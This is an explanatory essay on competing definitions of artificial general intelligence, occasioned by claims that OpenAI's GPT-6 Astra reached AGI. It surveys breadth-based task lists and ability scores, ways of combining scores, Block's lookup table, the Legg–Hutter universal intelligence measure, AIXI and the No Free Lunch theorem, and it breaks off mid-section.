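# What makes intelligence general: breadth, transfer, learning, autonomy and open-endedness

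## What "general" means and five ways to define it

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose intelligence, like a person's, is not limited to one kind of problem. People who use the term disagree about what "general" means. Some mean that the system can do many different things. Others mean that it can handle things nobody prepared it for, learn new skills as it works, pursue goals without supervision, or continually find new things to learn. A system can have one of these properties and lack another, so two people who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about whether it is AGI.

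The disagreement became very public in September 2026. On the 3rd, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether Astra met the definition. Fried reports that he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train the model, wrote on the social network X that AGI had arrived.

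Brockman acknowledged that the term AGI is loose. He called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. Before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said he expected some model to cross most people's threshold for AGI, perhaps the previous one, Astra or the next. Huang gave a specific test on Lex Fridman's podcast in March, which was whether an AI could create a $1 billion company. The September post did not mention this test, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

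So neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The AGI Society made this point a week after the launch in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Some of the results are very strong, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a system operates ordinary computer software. Others leave plenty of room for improvement, such as 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, even with tools.

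There were no Astra results to report for other proposals. In the imitation game, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In the Lovelace test, a machine has to originate something that its designers cannot explain through its design. For both tests, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The missing results don't count against Astra, but the published ones cover only part of what researchers have meant by general intelligence, so a confident verdict in either direction is partly a guess. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, doubted in Information Age that a single test for AGI will ever exist, because the intelligence it would have to measure is general.

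There was also some question of which system deserved the credit. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society therefore declined to count the proof as an ability of Astra's, and noted that it still awaited independent scrutiny. Declining seems right, because if generality is a property of one system, pooling the best results of several cannot establish it.

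### What an AI system is made of

It is less obvious than it sounds what "one system" is, and a few terms help.

A task is something to be done, such as proving a theorem or booking a tennis court, together with a way to tell how well it went. An environment is whatever a system acts on and gets responses from, such as a video game, a web browser or a kitchen. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks or environments with scoring rules, so that people can compare systems.

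The model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights, a list of numbers that can run to billions, determine which output each input produces. During training, software sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. A large language model (LLM), the kind behind ChatGPT, gets most of its knowledge by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text.

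Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training, so correcting the model later doesn't change them. The model can use new information only if it is in the context window, the limited amount of material the model can read at once, such as the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. Once a correction drops out of the window, the model can no longer use it unless it has been saved elsewhere and is put back.

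An agent is a system that acts in an environment over many steps and chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. A language model on its own only produces output. It becomes an agent when it runs in a harness, the software that feeds it inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. The harness can change a result substantially. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness and 99.9% with the same weights in a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. Someone who says that Astra is general might mean the weights or the weights plus a particular harness, and these can get different scores on the same test.

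### Scope, standard and budget

Calling a system "general" also leaves three things unspecified: which tasks or environments it is general over (the scope), how well it must do on them (the performance standard), and what resources it may use, including time, money, computation, practice and help from people (the resource budget). Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds much the same gaps in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort.

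The billion-dollar company test sets a standard that anyone could check, but it does not specify a budget. Gil Luria, a technology analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, was waiting to see either a business that one person had built with an AI model or one that an agent had built alone, which are very different feats. The scope is also odd, because founding a company takes many skills but is only one project, and most people we would call generally intelligent could not do it.

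A widely cited definition sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Roytburg makes this concrete with a list of ten tasks by the AI critic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, who would take success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. One task is to laugh at the right moments in a film, which nearly everybody can do. Another is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult can do. A third is to master a new video game within hours, which also limits the time allowed for learning. Because the list applies several different standards at once, a system could match nearly any well-educated adult and still fail it.

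The budget is the easiest of the three to forget. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6, another OpenAI model, to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but Halperin told Roytburg that he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". Whether the system counts as able to do this task depends on whether the budget includes the user's time.

### Narrow and general

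The term AGI tends to conflate how good a system is with how general it is. Musser separates the two in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* by comparing a pocket calculator with the first large language models. The calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it is better at arithmetic than any human and can do nothing else. The early language models were general but weak, since they would attempt almost any kind of request but wrote rather badly.

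People now often confuse the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains to Musser that many people say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed AGI when it was unfashionable, regards the human level as an arbitrary point on the scale. If he is right, "human-level" describes a standard of performance, and a system could be general while performing well below it.

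A system can be trained on a single task without being narrow. Language models, for example, are trained to predict the next word. Agüera y Arcas argues that a model cannot do this well without picking up grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and that it can then attempt things nobody directly trained it to do. For this reason, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared in 2023 that AGI was already here. Human brains do not seem to work this way, since people who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but the argument only has to hold for language models.

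Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, is unpersuaded. Bach says a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than a person after reading far less, whereas present models have to read the whole internet first. Bach could accept everything Agüera y Arcas says about what the models can do, because Bach is judging how much they needed to learn from rather than the range of requests they can take on. Even after specifying scope, standard and budget, one still has to specify what is supposed to be general, such as a system's abilities or its way of learning.

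### Five candidates

- Breadth is the range of different tasks that a system can already do to a stated standard. By this criterion an assistant that drafts contracts, explains thermodynamics and fixes software is more general than a chess engine, however it came by its skills.
- Transfer is the use of what a system learned in one domain to do better in another for which it was not prepared. If a program trained only on chess then picked up Go faster than an untrained one, that would be transfer, while a program trained on both games from the start would merely have breadth.
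- Learning new skills without retraining means becoming good at an unfamiliar task during use, with no new training run to change the weights. People who favour this criterion care about how little experience the system needs, and usually also about whether the skill is still there next week.
- Autonomous goal pursuit is acting towards a goal without step-by-step direction from someone else. The goal may still come from a person, though Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, reserves the word "general" for systems that form their own.
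- Open-ended self-directed learning is choosing for oneself what to learn next, and continuing to produce things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. A program that mastered every game anyone gave it and then sat idle would not qualify.

### What a system can do and what it can learn to do

Breadth concerns what a system can do now, while transfer and learning new skills concern what it can come to do. A newborn child can do almost nothing but will learn a language, a trade and many other skills. A hypothetical chatbot could pass exams in every university subject but retain nothing from one conversation to the next. The chatbot is general and the child is not if we define generality by current abilities, and the reverse is true if we define it by learning.

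Most people would hesitate to call the child's intelligence narrow, which counts in favour of the learning definitions. Another point in their favour is that no list of tasks is ever complete, so anyone who scores a system on what it can do has to rely on having chosen the right tasks. But an employer or the victim of a cyberattack is affected by what a system does, and has little reason to care how much it had to read to learn to do it. It also seems odd to deny that a machine that could do everything was general merely because it had learned slowly.

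Aguilera Briones groups definitions by what they count as an achievement, so two definitions of "human-level" AI belong to different families if one measures task output and the other measures learning efficiency. Aguilera Briones then tested a common claim against each family: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on skill acquisition or psychological profile. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that the systems were replacing human labour. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are out of date and may never have been very firm. The split between families is more durable because they measure different quantities, however much the models improve.

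Testing for learning takes a different kind of benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how many actions the model used on each level next to a human baseline, as well as whether it finished. Nobody explains the environment's rules, and each action gives the player a little more experience of it, so a low count suggests that the player worked out the rules quickly. A high score on a mathematics benchmark doesn't show how quickly a system learns, because the system may have reasoned its way through new problems or may have seen many similar ones before.

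Even people who agree that learning is what makes intelligence general can disagree about who has to do the learning and where the result has to be stored. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that language models had already done their learning, and that AGI might be a model that keeps learning. Brockman answered that it is a detail whether memories are stored in the weights or in a scratchpad (a file of notes the system writes for itself), as long as the whole system learns from its user and adapts. Kriuk is much stricter. If a person chooses the wording of a prompt or the settings for further training, Kriuk counts that person as doing part of the adapting. Kriuk concludes that as models have grown larger, their coverage has grown a great deal, but their ability to adapt unaided has grown much less.

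Autonomy and open-endedness do not fit neatly on either side of this line. An agent can pursue a goal for days using only the skills it had at the start, in which case its autonomy describes how it acts and involves no learning. Open-ended learning is a form of learning, but unlike the other learning criteria, it requires the system rather than its user to decide what is worth learning next.

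## Breadth: how many kinds of task a system can do

Breadth is the range of different tasks that a system can already do to a stated standard. Measuring it requires choosing a list of tasks and a standard, and the best-known proposals differ mainly in these choices.

### The Levels of AGI grid

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems into a grid. The rows show performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The columns show generality, defined as the range of tasks on which a system reaches the target performance. The examples below come from the paper, and the ratings date from September 2023.

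| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
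| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none yet |

To earn a level in the general column, a system must reach the standard on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did most other things at the Emerging level, so Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI". (A separate scale in the same paper grades autonomy.)

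The percentiles are more demanding than they look because they compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. An accountant who speaks no Japanese and cannot program is far below the median Japanese speaker and the median programmer in those skills. If the list contains many specialised skills, hardly anyone is Competent at most of it.

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass, a gap that Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* also pointed out. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. A tester could then show that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

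The general column also measures more than breadth. Its tasks include learning new skills, because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. A machine with a very large but fixed set of skills might therefore not belong there. The grid also has no column between a "clearly scoped" set of tasks and a "wide range" of them. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column for systems that handle complex tasks in several domains.

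### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the "well-educated adult" definition of AGI. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built over many decades by analysing which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow abilities such as induction below those.

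Hendrycks and colleagues score a system on ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and divide those points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, working out what other people believe 2, planning 1 and adaptation 1. One test of adaptation is a card-sorting game in which the player hears only "right" or "wrong" and must infer the rule. A system that scores all 100 points is an AGI by their definition.

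| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, because the standard is what a well-educated adult can do, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on research-level problems could not add any points. This limit is deliberate, since the equal weights are meant to reward breadth, and it makes the overall score quite insensitive to much of what has improved most since 2025.

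Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, warns that tests designed for people were made to tell people apart and can mislead when given to machines. A person who scores well on one test usually has many abilities it doesn't measure, but Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that a machine with the same score may not have them. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing many abilities directly, including ones so basic that nobody would bother to test them in an educated adult.

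Their project page still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published in November, relies on their 2025 figures. The 57% is one 2025 model's score, so quoting it as an estimate for the models of late 2026 would be a mistake.

### Paid work

Tasks can also be taken from the economy. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed an "employment test", in which programs must do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. The test was meant to replace the Turing test. His 1998 textbook had defined AI as the attempt to build a machine that passes the Turing test, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's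 *Artificial Intelligence*.

Nilsson's test covers physical work, since his sample of jobs, which the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces, includes roofer's helper and dishwasher as well as financial examiner and marriage counsellor. The Charter's wording seems to cover physical work too, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. OpenAI also requires a system to do better work than a human, whereas Nilsson requires acceptable work.

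Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs, but later required only that they be able to automate them. He changed the requirement partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did, according to *What is AGI?* (2013) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Morris and colleagues also prefer to judge machines by their potential, because laws or customs can keep a capable machine out of a job.

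MIRI suggests fixing a list of important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each. It concedes that this is a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass every exam, but argues that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each. That seems true, but it defends human generality by pointing to what people can learn, while the test was supposed to measure what a system can already do.

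Economic value is also an imperfect guide to breadth. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. Morris and colleagues note that some tasks we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creation, may have no well-defined price.

A list of economic tasks can give a very different picture of a system's breadth from a list of psychological abilities. The Washington Post (2026) reported in January on the Remote Labor Index, a study that gave AI systems projects such as animating a product in 3D, transcribing music and coding a web game. The best system completed 2.5% of them, months after Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 an ability score of 57%. The two figures differ mainly because a paying customer needs the whole project finished, whereas the ability score gives credit for each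 part. Progress in AI had little to do with the gap, although the 2.5% is now old too.

### Tasks have no natural unit

All of these measures require counting tasks, and there is no natural way to do that. A shop owner counts "doing the accounts" as one task, while the bookkeeper counts it as several hundred. Nilsson's sample has one entry for geographers and one for retail salespeople, although far more people work in shops than in geography. The fraction of jobs automated therefore depends on whether we count job titles, workers, hours or wages.

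The ability score has the same problem. The November paper takes its list of sixteen broad abilities from Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who co-wrote the AGI definition. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell. McGrew's list also treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, whereas the AGI score treats them as two. Merging them, and so averaging over nine abilities instead of ten, raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. If we instead start from the AGI score's ten abilities and count each of the five branches of mathematics as a separate ability, GPT-5 scores 69% with the same answers.

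It is hard to see what would make any one of these divisions correct. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also lists ten faculties, but its ten include attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* (Hernández-Orallo) uses fourteen.

The weights are just as contestable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) computes generality by giving half the weight to the average of four cognitive abilities and half to sensorimotor ability, so a system with perfect cognitive scores but no sensorimotor ability would score 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues do not test motor skills at all, and they acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable.

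Even after settling the list of abilities and their weights, we have to choose how to combine the scores. A system that scores 57 on all ten abilities has the same average, 57, as one that scores 100 on five and 14 on the other five. But the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is 57 for the first system and $\sqrt{100\times 14}\approx 37$ for the second, because low scores shrink the product.

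The right mean to use depends on whether a strength can make up for a weakness. If a customer sends the system a contract on Monday and an equation on Tuesday, the arithmetic mean is a fair summary, because doing badly on one doesn't spoil the other. If every job needs all ten abilities, the weakest one matters most. Real work falls somewhere between these two cases.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rescored the published profiles along this whole range. For scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ the generalised mean is

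$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=1$, $M_p$ is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. $M_p$ approaches the geometric mean as $p$ goes to 0, and the lowest score as $p$ goes to minus infinity. Fourati's own measure averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, whereas their ordinary averages in the version of the scores Fourati used were 27% and 58%.

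Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. The true geometric mean is zero because GPT-5 scored zero on one ability, but Fourati replaces any zero with one millionth of the full score. Replacing it with one hundredth, which is still a very bad score, would give a geometric mean of about 39%. The 16% therefore mostly reflects the choice of replacement value, and the combined 24% also depends on that choice.

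Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect percentages on different scales to match. Fourati's general complaint about averages still seems right. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total can hide a crippling weakness, and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

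*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes a stricter approach. It groups tests into families, takes the worst result in each and requires a pass in every family. Excellent mathematics therefore can't make up for poor memory, but the counting problem remains, because splitting a family in two adds another requirement that a system can fail.

### How broad the models of late 2026 are

Astra can do a very wide range of tasks given as text. Its results on research mathematics and on the expert-written questions of Humanity's Last Exam cover so many fields that no one person could match them. It is also good at using computers, but less consistent. Besides the 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the AGI Society lists 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a computer's command line, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

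We can't find the weak spots just by ranking these scores, because the tests differ in difficulty. Astra missed 43% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but few people could answer most of them, so that score doesn't really suggest that it lacks abilities an educated adult has. Failing more than a quarter of tasks in ordinary software probably does, since an educated adult could be expected to do most of them.

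The scores also don't place Astra in the Levels grid, which needs human percentiles. Burnell and colleagues propose to collect them by giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and reporting what share of the sample a system beats on each faculty. This standard is easier to meet than that of Morris and colleagues. A mediocre chess program beats most adults but not most serious chess players. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues still saw large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so part of any current profile would be blank.

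The AGI Society also reports no evaluations of Astra in robotics, although the areas it covers range from reasoning and browsing to cybersecurity and professional work. Whether this matters depends on the list of tasks used. The ability score would not change if Astra could control a robot, but Nilsson's employment test requires a system to wash dishes and help a roofer.

### The giant table and the switchboard

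Even if we agreed on a list of tasks and a system did well on all of them, many people would want to know how it did so before calling it general. Two imaginary machines show why.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table. Its programmers write down everything a judge might type to open a conversation, a sensible reply to each opening, everything the judge might type next, and so on up to some fixed length. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the next line. It passes a Turing test of that length, but Block concluded that the only intelligence involved was the programmers'. They could extend the table to cover contracts, proofs and engine faults, so the machine could handle as many kinds of task as we like.

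Morris and colleagues could reply that a table that handles every task on the list gives its users what a brilliant assistant would have given them, because they judge capabilities rather than processes. This is a good reason to care about breadth, but it doesn't show that the table is general. The programmers did all the problem-solving in advance, and the machine can do nothing with an input that isn't in the table.

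It is also impossible to build. If the judge has a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation of twenty turns needs $1000^{20}=10^{60}$ branches, and the Earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms. A real system with that much breadth must use a method that needs far less storage than looking up answers. So breadth can be good evidence of generality in real machines, even if generality consists in something else.

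The evidence is weaker when a system has trained on questions like those in the test, because the system is then a little closer to Block's table. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, makes a similar argument. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises it as saying that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data.

The second machine is a switchboard that sends each request to one of a thousand narrow programs, such as a chess engine, a translator or a tax calculator. This one could exist. MIRI discussed a version called "Kludge AI" and said it would not be generally intelligent, because it might not cope with an arbitrary new problem or apply what it learned in one domain to another.

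Burnell and colleagues would test such a machine as a whole, and they point out that the human brain also has modules with different functions. They admit the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when somebody builds a better harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, regard a search tool that compensates for a model's unreliable recall as a workaround that can create an illusion of generality.

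The comparison with the brain fails because the switchboard's programs never exchange anything, whereas Burnell and colleagues describe the brain's modules as interconnected. The switchboard therefore couldn't do a job that needs two programs together, such as translating a contract and checking it against foreign tax law. A thousand programs form 499,500 pairs. If each pair counts as a task alongside the thousand single ones, the switchboard covers about 0.2% of the tasks. To handle the rest, the router would have to divide up each job, pass results between programs and detect when those results conflict. A router that could do this for any pair would be doing much of the thinking itself.

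## Can anything be general over all possible tasks?

One way to avoid arguing about which tasks belong on the list is to include every possible task. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula that used the widest range of environments they could define.

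### Universal intelligence

Each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can move up or down and earns a reward whenever its move differs from the previous one. The available reward halves each turn, so the total stays finite. An agent that always alternates earns the full total, one that moves at random earns half of it on average, and one that always moves up earns nothing.

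The universal intelligence of an agent is its expected reward in every environment, weighted and added up:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, including ones with an element of chance, provided that their total reward never exceeds 1.
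- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score.

An environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of $2^{-3}=1/8$, and one with a 10-bit description has a weight of $2^{-10}=1/1024$. If an agent expects a reward of 0.8 in both, the simpler environment adds 0.1 to its score and the other adds less than 0.001. The agent would need to do equally well in 128 ten-bit environments to make up for failing in one three-bit environment.

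Unequal weights are unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, the expected next number in the intelligence-test sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. We consider 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

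The measure separates generality from capability quite well. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, performs very well in one environment, which has a small weight, and badly almost everywhere else, so its score is very low. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that records which action has paid off after each observation and usually repeats the best one. This learner would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns nearly anywhere.

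It also measures more than breadth. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, and it never recovers the rewards it misses while finding out, so quick learners score higher. (The formula builds goals into intelligence too, since it counts nothing but reward.)

A score over "all environments" still depends mostly on the simple ones, though. The weights add up to at most 1, so a finite number of simple environments must account for nearly all of the total, and infinitely many others share the rest. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) calls this a bias and illustrates it with a cut-off of 100 bits. Almost all environments have longer descriptions than that, but they hardly affect the score.

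### AIXI

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with the weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ as initial probabilities. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments in which that observation was likely and lowers the rest. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

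Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute $K$. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether they will ever stop. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that, for the standard version of AIXI, no program can even make a series of guesses at the next action that is sure to settle eventually on the right one. One obstacle is that two actions may be exactly equally good, which is hard to establish. A program can approximate a slightly less than perfect version in this way, using a modified definition of future reward, but nobody could tell when the guesses had settled.

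The score itself is also computable only as a limit, which makes it difficult to turn into a practical test, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg and Hutter suggested generating random programs, using them as environments and weighting the results by program length. They did not know how people would score. They thought the human brain "quite specialised", since much of it is set up to process signals from human sense organs, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might do comparatively well.

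If later rewards count for less and less, a giant table of ready-made replies like Block's can score as close to AIXI as we like, provided it contains enough of AIXI's first moves. This is not a problem for Legg and Hutter, who, like Morris and colleagues, judge only performance.

### Choosing the reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a few bits would describe the game. Legg and Hutter's reference machine for measuring $K$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines, and the formula doesn't specify which to use.

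The traditional defence is that the choice of universal machine matters little. Any universal machine can imitate any other with the help of a translation program, so switching machines lengthens descriptions by at most a fixed number of bits. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the usual practice in the mathematical theory of program length is to prove only results that hold for every universal machine. But even a 20-bit translation program can change an environment's weight by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million.

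When the task is only to predict a sequence, a bad choice of machine causes a limited number of mistakes, because further data eventually correct it. An agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, so it may never get the data it needs. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) imagined an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed routine, but gives no more reward once the agent departs from it. On a machine that gives this environment enough weight, AIXI follows the routine as long as the reward is reasonably good, and so never discovers that it could safely depart from it. If the routine predicts one bit in three correctly, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

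It is just as easy to rig the measure. Someone could design an environment that gives no reward after the action AIXI would choose first and the maximum reward after any other, and then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. AIXI would then score at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently would score at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score on some reference machine. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

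Using a simple or natural machine instead of these seemingly contrived ones might avoid the problem. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking, but they expected little difference between simple machines when the agents were highly intelligent. They may well be right, but nobody has managed to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried ranking machines by how easily they can imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring a short translation to some approved machine doesn't help either, because somebody has to choose the approved machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the partial result that any natural class of machines would have to exclude those that give environments arbitrary weights.

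Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, proposed a condition that narrows the choice. They allowed negative rewards and required every environment to have the same complexity as a twin in which all rewards and punishments are swapped. An agent that ignores rewards then scores zero, as seems right. The simplest rigged environment also no longer affects the score, because its twin rewards the action that it punishes and the two cancel out. But the condition can't prevent rigging in general. An environment could begin with a tiny reward and its twin with a tiny punishment, and an agent that happened to respond suitably to each signal would do well in both. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes symmetry as a candidate for a desirable property, though it also describes such properties as elusive.

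Alexander and Hutter also suggest that dependence on the machine may be desirable, because there are many kinds of intelligence. One could measure chess intelligence, for example, by picking a machine on which chess-like environments are easy to program. That is a reasonable use of the formula, but on such a machine Deep Blue might count as highly intelligent. The formula would then measure performance over a scope somebody had chosen, much as the task lists do.

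It's hard to see how any formula of this kind could avoid the problem. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. So if two agents get different results, each must beat the other somewhere, and their ranking depends on how much weight the formula gives each environment.

### No Free Lunch

A better-known result leads many people to conclude that general intelligence is impossible. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved their No Free Lunch theorem about search, the problem of finding a good solution among many candidates. Let $X$ be a finite set of candidates, $Y$ a finite set of possible values, and $f$ a function that gives each candidate its value. A search algorithm tries $m$ different candidates, choosing each in the light of the earlier results, and so obtains a list $d$ of $m$ values. For any two algorithms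 $a_1$ and $a_2$, and any list $d$,

$$\sum_f P(d\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d\mid f,m,a_2),$$

where the sum runs over every function from $X$ to $Y$. If all functions are equally likely, then, every algorithm does equally well on average, however we score the values it finds. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives an example. Suppose we want the lowest point of a landscape. Over all possible landscapes, an algorithm that always heads uphill does as well as one that heads downhill.

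Wolpert had proved a similar theorem about learning from examples. Suppose, for example, that a program has studied a thousand mushrooms, each labelled edible or not, and must now judge two new ones. Each new mushroom could be edible or not, so there are four possible cases. The table shows how many answers are right in each case for two different pairs of guesses.

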